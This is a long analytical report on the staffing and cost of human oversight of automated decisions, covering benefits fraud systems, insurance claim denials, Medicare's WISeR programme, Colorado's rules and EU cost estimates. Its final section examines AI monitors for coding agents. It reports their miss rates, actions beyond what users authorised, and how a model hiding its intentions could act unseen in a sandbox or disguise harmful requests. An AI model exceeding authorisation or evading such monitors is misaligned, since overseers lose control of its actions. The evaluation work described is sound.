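In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers'. When the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could record fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. According to press reports, the agency laid off about 400 people, a third of its staff, around the time of the launch.

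The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from a period of about two years. The computer had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of these were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, although those cases may have been of a different kind. If each finding took an hour to re-examine, the review would have occupied 37 employees for a year.

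Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly across the year. A student who worked only in the summer could therefore appear to have had undeclared earnings while on benefits. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At its peak the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing.

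Many of them needed to speak to someone. Callers to Centrelink, the benefits agency, got a busy signal about 55 million times in 2016–17, up from about 29 million the year before. Those totals include repeated attempts and calls of every kind, so Robodebt was only part of the cause. Tribunal rulings in 2017 found that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using the method, so the rulings corrected only individual debts.

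Officials had forecast that the Robodebt scheme would save about A$4.7 billion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme had saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay the scheme's victims another A$475 million.

Both systems applied fixed rules, not modern AI, so their error rates do not show how often a current model would be wrong. But an agency using current AI could still make the same staffing mistake as these two agencies, which increased accusations far beyond what their staff could check and relied on the people they accused to find the errors.

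### Why the savings arrive before the costs

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and staff spend 15 minutes checking each one. The checks take 25,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 15 employees at the 1,707 annual working hours used earlier. If the agency drops the checks, the saving appears in its budget immediately.

Suppose that 10% of the unchecked decisions are wrongful refusals, that half of the people affected appeal, and that each appeal takes staff four hours. Handling the appeals then takes 20,000 hours a year, the work of about 12 employees. If the appeals take six months to arrive, the agency has excellent results until then, but afterwards it needs most of its former staff back. If it doesn't replace them, its backlog grows by 10,000 hours every six months.

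The agency can calculate its break-even point by dividing the time per check by the time per appeal, which here is 0.25 ÷ 4, or 6.25%. Checking every decision saves staff time if it prevents appeals in more than 6.25% of cases. An evaluation that ends after six months would not capture this saving.

Few people appeal, however. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2018 that patients and doctors appealed against only about 1% of refusals by private Medicare plans, and that the plans reversed about 75% of the refusals they reconsidered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 75% figure cannot be applied to all refusals. But if only 1% of the wrongly refused people in the example appealed, the agency would spend 400 hours a year on appeals and regard the cut as a success, while the other 9,900 people would remain wrongly refused. An agency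 that wants to know its error rate should check a random sample of refusals, because a low number of appeals is weak evidence that its decisions are right.

### Insurance doctors who refused claims in seconds

In 2023 ProPublica used internal documents to describe how the health insurer Cigna refused claims. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed refusals for the mismatched claims in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

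That is about 100 hours of work. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy 53 doctors full-time for the two months. When Cigna considered adding one more test to the list, it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, that it sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, and that nobody lost treatment because the review happened after treatment. Part of this is fair, since confirming that a billing code is missing from a list takes very little time. But a doctor's signature implies that someone with medical training considered whether the patient needed the test, and nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Patients who have already been treated may also have to pay the bill if the claim is denied.

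Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge did not rule that the batch refusals were unlawful. In February 2025, a judge in Minnesota let part of a similar case against UnitedHealth go ahead, over software that predicts how long patients will need nursing care. UnitedHealth says the software does not make coverage decisions.

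### How Medicare's WISeR programme works

Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for older people and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to ask for approval in advance. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, introduced that requirement in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies use AI to screen the requests, and a qualified clinician must review every refusal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, gives the companies 72 hours to answer requests sent through their portals, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

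Much of what is known about the programme comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. A company can earn up to 20% of the savings when it refuses care, but loses that payment if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also reduces payments to companies with poor scores for timeliness and accuracy, but by only 5% to 10%. On a refused treatment worth $1,000, a poor score would reduce a $200 payment to between $180 and $190.

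This arrangement gives a company little reason to pay for careful review. The company pays the same for a clinician's time whatever the clinician decides, but it earns a share of savings only if Medicare does not pay for the treatment. Losing that payment after a successful appeal gives the company some reason to review carefully, but only if patients appeal.

### What the WISeR records show about capacity

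*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 further pages in October. The pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson) describes the letters and the replies.

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's reply |
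|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a compressed start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals | None in the release |
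| Innovaccer, Ohio | Portal not working a month after its original deadline | None in the release |

Most of these failures concern letters and portals. More clinicians would not have helped a patient whose decision was complete but never sent. CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for correcting its missed deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that CMS's findings concerned the company's operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

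The timetable made these problems more likely, because WISeR started only six months after CMS announced it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request until the software was ready. This was a sensible choice for a company that could not yet carry out proper reviews. It protects patients from wrongful refusals, though Medicare then pays for treatment that it had intended to question. But a default approval is of little use until the doctor receives it, and in March doctors in Ohio were still complaining to CMS of waits lasting weeks, including one of more than a month and a half.

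According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. If a clinician spent ten minutes reviewing each refusal, 20,000 refusals would take about 3,300 hours, or eight clinicians working full-time for three months. The companies could probably have afforded that many. To judge whether they employed enough clinicians, the public would need to know how many they had and how long each review took. According to Representative DelBene's office (2026), CMS had not released comprehensive data on the programme by June 2026.

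### Early effects on patients and hospitals

According to a report by Senator Cantwell's office, requests from the University of Washington's medical system took an average of 15 to 20 days, and almost 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections in April. Hanson cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks. Cantwell's party, the Democrats, opposes the programme, but CMS's own records also show many late answers and one request that had waited 83 days.

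Some hospitals hired staff to handle the paperwork for WISeR, Medicare's AI program. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026), doctors said that WISeR had moved work and costs onto their own employees and that appeals could take weeks. A calculation of WISeR's savings that counts only Medicare's spending would leave out these employees' wages.

The programme has reduced treatment. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports on a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, which found that the number of targeted procedures fell by about 20% in the six states, compared with other states. Steroid injections fell by about 15% between January and June. Use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, which is good evidence that WISeR caused the fall.

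The researchers could not tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. Medicare saves the money immediately whether or not patients needed the care. If some of them did need the injections, going without will later lead to appeals, further treatment or unrecorded pain.

### Physicians in Texas reversed many refusals

Results from Texas suggest that clinicians can do more than confirm the software's proposals. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore changed the outcome for 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or about 58%.

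Reviewers who were approving refusals by reflex would not have reversed so many. The Texas contractor, Cohere Health, was also not among the four companies in the released letters. The Texas case is the closest the WISeR evidence comes to a counterexample, and it is consistent with the Swedish breast screening trial, in which specialists used software to direct their attention but made the final decision themselves.

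It is still a modest success. The figures do not show whether the remaining 16 refusals were correct, or how long patients waited for the second decision. Sending 38% of requests to a physician is also expensive if most of them deserve approval. Cohere could save its physicians considerable time by improving the first screening. Cutting the physician review instead would be a mistake, because 22 in every 100 patients would then have received a refusal that a physician would have reversed.

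### Colorado makes companies prove that review was real

Colorado has rules that treat a reviewer's time and authority as matters of evidence. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, passed in May 2026, covers decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance when software "materially influences" them. The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November.

*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2, under which the state presumes that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced a decision if the company reviewed it before or while deciding. The company can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial other information and had "the time reasonably necessary", the authority and the expertise to do so. Evidence that the company has decided against the software's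 output also helps.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who sees each candidate's AI score but also reads work samples and interviews everyone. The employer can probably rebut the presumption in that case if it has evidence of the review. It cannot do so if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list. A successful rebuttal takes the decision outside the Act, so companies have a reason to give reviewers enough time and to record it. The EU's AI Act does not mention reviewers' time.

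People who receive an unfavourable decision from a covered system can also ask for human review. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Act says the reviewer must be trained, be able to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the system's limits and not default to its output. The company must confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and Staney reports that AI may not assist with the review. The 45-day deadline makes staffing much easier than WISeR's 72-hour limit does, because a company can spread a surge in requests over several weeks.

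Companies owe this review only where it is "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists cost, the availability of qualified staff and the potential harm to the consumer among the factors. This could reward a company for dismissing its reviewers, since it could then say that none were available. Companies must support a refusal with specific evidence, which offers some protection, but regulators should ask why the staff are unavailable.

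Records of how long a reviewer spent on a case and what authority they had cannot prove that they thought carefully. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that people justify decisions in their own words, but a tired reviewer can copy a reason from the previous case.

The law would not have applied to most of the organisations described here. It does not cover state and local governments, and it generally exempts organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). It would therefore exclude unemployment agencies like Michigan's and most health insurers.

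The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later because the AI company xAI has challenged it in court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after a judge rules on xAI's motion. The company had 28 days from the rules' adoption to file that motion.

Businesses object that they cannot plan for the expense. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs and asked for at least a year's delay. The request for an estimate is reasonable, and the cost of reviews depends heavily on how many people ask for one. If a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year, a tenth of them request a review and each review takes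 45 minutes, the reviews take 1,500 hours, slightly less than one full-time job. If half of them ask, the lender needs more than four reviewers.

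## Surveys and cost estimates of staff, money and skills

Colorado's rules and the EU's AI Act both depend on organisations being able to find overseers with enough time and expertise. Surveys give some idea of how many can, but most cover "AI governance", the wider work of setting rules for AI, assessing its risks and checking compliance. People in these jobs mostly write policies and approve projects, and few watch a system on shift, so a company could have a large governance team and still have too few overseers.

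### How many people work on AI governance

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the professional association IAPP and Credo AI, which sells governance software, has the most detailed staffing figures. IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. Of these, 64% thought their organisation's AI governance budget was too small and 18% thought it was sufficient. On average, respondents expected their organisations to need 9.8 people for AI governance over the next year, and 10 of 671 expected to need nobody.

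The report treats the 9.8 as extra staff, but this is hard to reconcile with its findings that only 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional and that there was no sign teams would grow much. Many respondents probably counted everyone who would have some governance duties. Ten lawyers and engineers who each spend an hour a week on these duties together provide only a quarter of a full-time job.

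People who work in governance also have reason to want bigger budgets, and people uninterested in the subject are less likely to respond. The survey is good evidence that these professionals feel short of resources, but not of how many more overseers are needed. It is also more than two years old.

Much of the work falls to privacy staff. Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024), in *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on an extra responsibility. Yet ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, reports that the median privacy team shrank from eight people to five in a year. If such a team spends a fifth of its time on AI, its contribution has fallen from 1.6 full-time posts to one. Part of the drop may be due to different organisations answering each year.

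A chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of organisations giving AI-specific governance roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives the widely repeated figure that such roles expanded by 17% in a year. The chart cannot show how many of these jobs there are, because it counts an organisation with one such post the same as an organisation with fifty.

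McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveyed about 500 organisations for its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. Among companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with exactly $30 billion, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue, and that money has to cover software and legal advice as well as staff. More respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a problem (59%) than a lack of resources (48%), so larger budgets alone may not be enough.

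Interviews help show how understaffing affects the work. The review *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes practitioners who remain heavily outnumbered by AI developers, work beyond their formal roles and burn out. Some said that unreasonable deadlines left them time for only superficial bias checks.

### What companies say about their own oversight

In surveys with direct questions about oversight, many respondents do not know how their organisation handles it. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people in IT audit, governance, security and related fields. Only 36% said people approve most AI actions beforehand. Another 26% said people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people step in only when alerted. A fifth did not know how their organisation oversaw AI decisions, and 56% did not know how quickly it could halt an AI system after a security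 incident.

The "don't know" answers may be the most informative, because respondents have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance. Some of them may have little to do with AI systems, but an organisation whose auditors and security staff don't know how long a shutdown takes has probably not practised one.

Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. More than half said that their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. This doesn't necessarily mean that oversight has failed, since a system that asks for help when it needs it would also fit the description. But 87% wanted better ways to approve, monitor and control AI.

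Few surveys ask how long oversight takes. ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* (2026) describes one exception, a poll of 270 chief financial officers by Datarails, which sells finance software. The officers estimated that finance teams spend 26% of their week checking AI output, equivalent to the work of 2.6 people in a team of ten. They did not measure the time, and Datarails benefits if checking looks time-consuming. Still, the figure is a warning that reviewing output can take a large share of the working week without appearing on any staff list as oversight.

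Even accurate answers would not show how many errors reviewers catch. Two companies could each report that a person approves every AI action, though one reviewer spends three minutes on each of 100 actions a day and the other spends three seconds on each of 6,000. Both reviewers work five hours a day, but the second can hardly be reading anything. Measuring how many errors either one catches requires planting errors or re-examining a sample of the approved actions.

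Reported incidents are no substitute, because a company that monitors its AI badly will notice fewer of them. The samples are also very small. In McKinsey's survey, only 8% of organisations (about 40 of 500) reported an AI incident. The share of these that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18% in a year, a difference of about four organisations at this sample size.

### How many hospitals check their AI tools

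The data on hospitals are better, because the American Hospital Association asks all of them about their software. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers for the US government. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy with local data, 74% had checked for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

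These are encouraging figures, but they include hospitals that checked only a few models. The share that checked all or most of them was 71% for accuracy, 57% for bias and 58% for monitoring. The figures by type of hospital appear to use this stricter count, because they match those national totals:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
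| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (fewer than 25 beds, remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

The same distinction probably explains why two sources differ on how many hospitals evaluated their models for bias in 2023. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported only 44%, while Chang and colleagues report 73%. Chang and colleagues also give 44% as the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

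Money seems to affect whether hospitals evaluate models locally. According to Healthcare Dive, the study with the 44% figure found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to report local evaluation, as were those that belonged to a system or built their own models. A hospital group can also spread the cost of one specialist team over many sites. Part of the gap between system members and other hospitals may come from the survey's wording. Respondents reported whether models had been tested on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small member hospital could answer yes because a larger one had done the work, even if their patients differed.

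About half of hospitals responded, and Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences between respondents and non-respondents. The person answering was typically the chief information officer. On the monitoring question, 18% answered "don't know", which leaves only about 3% who said they monitored no models. If the person in charge of a hospital's software does not know whether anyone monitors it, the hospital may well have no effective monitoring.

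Three quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. In these hospitals, each group could assume that another was doing the evaluation.

### What it costs to assess one clinical model

Published accounts of how many hours an audit takes are rare. In a 2022 audit at Stanford, Lu, Sattler and colleagues examined two models that identify patients who may be near the end of life, to guide conversations about their future care. They compared the models' predictions with doctors' judgements and looked for differences between groups of patients. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months, or about 58 hours per model.

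If a hospital spent 58 hours a year auditing each of 20 models, it would need 1,160 hours, about two thirds of one employee's working year. A large hospital can afford that. A hospital with 25 beds may have nobody with the right skills, and it cannot easily hire a part-time statistician. A faulty model could also stay in use for months while staff obtain the data to test it. Stanford's clinicians most often named poor demographic records and lack of access to data as barriers.

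*SCITUS* (2026), a framework for Canadian organisations in any sector, gives planning estimates of a similar size, though these are not records of time worked. It allows 20 to 40 hours to find and document each AI system and 8 to 16 for a first impact assessment. The whole programme takes 600 to 1,500 hours in its first year, less than one full-time job, and most of that time goes to setting it up. Monitoring software adds $10,000 to $100,000 a year, and someone still has to investigate each warning it produces.

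### How the EU estimated the cost of oversight

The European Commission commissioned its main cost estimate before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used a standard method for estimating the burden of regulation. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, estimated how long the tasks would take and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour, the European average for the information and communication sector.

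For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, the total was estimated at about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. Human oversight made up about a quarter of this, at €7,764 a year according to SQ Magazine (2026). The Commission's proposal gave a range of €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each user of a high-risk system.

At €32 an hour, €7,764 pays for 243 hours of work a year, or 40 minutes a day, which is enough to check 13 outputs for three minutes each. The table uses the same wage and varies the amount of oversight for the benefits system described earlier, which makes 10,000 decisions a day.

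| Arrangement | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| The study's estimate | 243 | €7,764 |
| One person watching at all times | 8,760 | €280,320 |
| Checking one benefits decision in 20 | 9,125 | €292,000 |
| Checking every benefits decision | 182,500 | €5.84 million |

The estimate may be reasonable for a system that makes a few decisions a day, or for one whose output a professional would check anyway. It is far too low for a busy system, because the work depends on the number of outputs and the hours of operation, not on what the software cost to develop. The wage matters much less, since doubling it to pay for specialists would double the cost, while checking every benefits decision multiplies the cost by about 750.

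Critics at the time focused on other parts of the calculation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the Commission's figures to predict that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, replied that critics had wrongly applied the costs to all AI investment. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, within the Commission's range of 5% to 15%. The 17% figure also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements in their normal business.

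CEPS's first objection alone would greatly reduce the total. If the €31 billion covered all AI investment and high-risk systems cost about as much as others, the total for 10% of systems would be €3.1 billion, and the Commission's range would give between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's report, agreed that the debate depended on the share of systems that would count as high-risk, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

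The other dispute was over quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. Mueller included the cost of setting one up, but Commission staff left it out because they believed most companies making AI systems already had one. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that this cost would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm by 40%.

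The 40% reduction in profit assumes a turnover of €10 million and a profit of €1 million, so the cost is €400,000. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The 40% therefore fits the first year at the highest estimate, when set-up and maintenance are added together. In later years, maintenance alone would reduce profit by about 7%. A start-up with lower profits could still find the first year very hard. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission rejected the €400,000 figure and said the think tank had confused the impact assessment with the supporting study.

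Intellera (2022) estimated costs for smaller firms separately, but relied on the same study. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, again used a figure of €31 billion in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* to argue for lighter rules on machinery and medical devices. A matching total from a lobby group is weak support for the original estimate. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so researchers cannot yet compare these forecasts with what companies spend to comply.

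### Staff at the bodies that check the overseers

Regulators need their own staff to check whether companies' oversight works. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the AI Act, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 and aimed to have 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). They work across six units, some of which promote AI rather than regulate it, so fewer are available for enforcement. One proposal would give 100 full-time staff to the safety unit and 200 to the team implementing the Act.

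National authorities will supervise most companies that use high-risk systems, and in early 2026 member states were still deciding how to organise and staff these authorities. The number of inspectors they need depends on what they check. Suppose a country has 10,000 such companies and inspects each once a year. If each inspection is a two-hour checklist, the authority needs 12 inspectors. If each is a two-day test of whether the overseer catches errors, it needs 94, so an understaffed authority will tend to choose the checklist.

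The UK AI Security Institute is better staffed for technical work, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. It tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, but it has no power to inspect a hospital or a benefits office, so its size is a poor measure of how well Britain supervises everyday oversight.

International rankings do not fill this gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments partly on whether they have a permanent body responsible for AI, a public budget for governing it and a recent audit of their work. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a government can meet all three with a very small team.

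### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

Money can pay for more overseers only if enough people have the skill to do the work. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, raised the possibility that using AI erodes that skill. Four centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors did without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

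Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients, compared with 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result is more worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI were included. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired.

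Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. Software that helps doctors find growths should have raised the rate, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients may explain part of the fall. Lost skill could have reduced both rates, but three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose so much of it. They may instead have become less attentive when the software was off.

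The study gives good reason to measure doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose. A stronger test would randomly assign centres to use AI or not, then have all the doctors work without it for a few weeks.

A hospital could ask each doctor to work without AI one day a week. This would take little extra staff time if unaided examinations last about as long, and the results would show any decline in the doctors' skills. But patients would be worse off if doctors miss more adenomas on those days, as the Polish figures suggest they might.

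Training might also help, but it is unclear what kind. Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Johannes Walter, an economic researcher, as saying there was little research on how to improve judges' use of AI advice, despite their extensive legal training. TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* reports a survey of 2,000 UK workers for O'Reilly, a company that sells courses, in which 35% had received no AI training or guidance and only 16% had training specific to their role.

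### Whether fewer junior jobs will mean fewer reviewers

Experienced reviewers usually learn by doing the work themselves and having someone correct their mistakes. The Business Today opinion article *The most underrated AI investment* argues that companies often automate this junior work first, which removes the way credit analysts and claims specialists develop the judgement to oversee AI.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence on junior jobs is mixed. In a 2025 study of US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. The study compared jobs within the same company, which ruled out some other explanations, such as some firms doing badly overall. But companies, particularly in technology,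 had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark up to 2024, though AI agents have become far more capable since then.

Neither study counted future reviewers, and a shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an insurer needs 20 senior reviewers who each stay for ten years, and one junior in four eventually becomes good enough for the role. It has to replace two reviewers a year, so it must hire eight juniors a year. If it hires only four, it can eventually sustain just ten reviewers. The insurer would save money immediately, but would notice the shortage only as its existing reviewers left. It could then try to recruit from competitors, but that would not work if they had cut their junior posts too.

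## Ways of reducing the need for human review and how well they have been tested

If experienced reviewers become scarce, organisations will have to use less of their time. They can send reviewers fewer cases, have software do some of the checking, or slow an AI system down when reviewers are busy. Most of the test results come from software companies, many of which tested their own products. These companies' coding agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

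### Sending people only the risky actions

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones. Kasneci and Kasneci propose that software handle low-risk actions, that a person confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and that high-risk ones also require independent verification.

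If a company's agents took 10,000 actions a day and each review took three minutes, reviewing every action would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 107 employees. A sorting rule that escalated only 5% of the actions to people would reduce this to 25 hours, the work of about five employees.

Suppose 50 of the 10,000 daily actions are harmful and the rule escalates 45 of them. The other five go ahead without review. They make up one in 1,900 of the actions that skip review, so the company would have to check about 5,700 such actions at random for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. At 100 checks a day, this would take 57 days, during which about 285 harmful actions would skip review. Testing the rule on invented harmful actions before using it would be much quicker, but would find only the kinds of harm that the testers thought of.

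Sorting can also help reviewers notice harmful actions, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. In this example, sorting raises harmful actions from 0.5% to 9% of what reviewers see. Under the simple model of rare errors used earlier, they would catch about 20 of the 50 harmful actions with sorting and two or three without it. The real gain is probably smaller, because the harmless actions that a rule escalates tend to look suspicious and are harder to tell from harmful ones.

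Asking people to review larger decisions also helps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of those rejections must be about preference rather than safety, but people seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a single command after many others.

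Users can undermine a rule for which actions need human approval by adding exceptions. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules permitted practically anything. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its users allowed every command that began with "python".

### Software that approves or blocks actions

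An automated monitor is software, often an AI model, that screens another system's behaviour and passes some cases to people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI combines a monitor with sorting actions. In an illustrative example of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage an agent can do. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, which left three for a person.

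A person who spent three minutes on each action would need 36 hours to review 720 actions and nine minutes to review three. But the reviewing agent never checks what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act there unseen, or make a harmful request look harmless.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage system for screening Claude Code's actions. Claude Code can read files and edit them within the project without a check. A fast filter checks most other actions, and a slower stage reasons about those the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At about three minutes per false alarm, a person would need about two hours to review those from the two-stage system, compared with about 42 hours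 for the filter alone.

The second stage also increased the miss rate. The full system let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user.

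OpenAI made the same choice for its automated code reviewer, accepting slightly more misses because people bypass checks that raise too many false alarms. This is reasonable if something else is likely to catch the misses, but many companies have no second check.

### Why measured miss rates vary so much

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. The test used 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had authorised, such as a vague request to clean up old branches of code. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%).

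The percentages BestHub gives imply that 51 of those actions never reached the monitor, probably because most were file edits within the project. The monitor missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, and Anthropic has since improved the monitor, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. However, improving a monitor cannot help with actions that the sorting rule never sends to it.

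Monitors that read only the text of a command can also miss harm. For example, the same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project folder and source code in another, depending on a file that it calls. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox, gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer blocks the command.

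Caper gives an AI reviewer a report of what has changed after a tool runs. It was tested on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless tasks. Without the report, the same AI reviewer blocked 61.8% of them. This is good evidence that AI reviewers need to see the effects of an action, and human reviewers would probably benefit too.

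| Test | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's own traffic | 17% of 52 actions | 0.4% of 10,000 |
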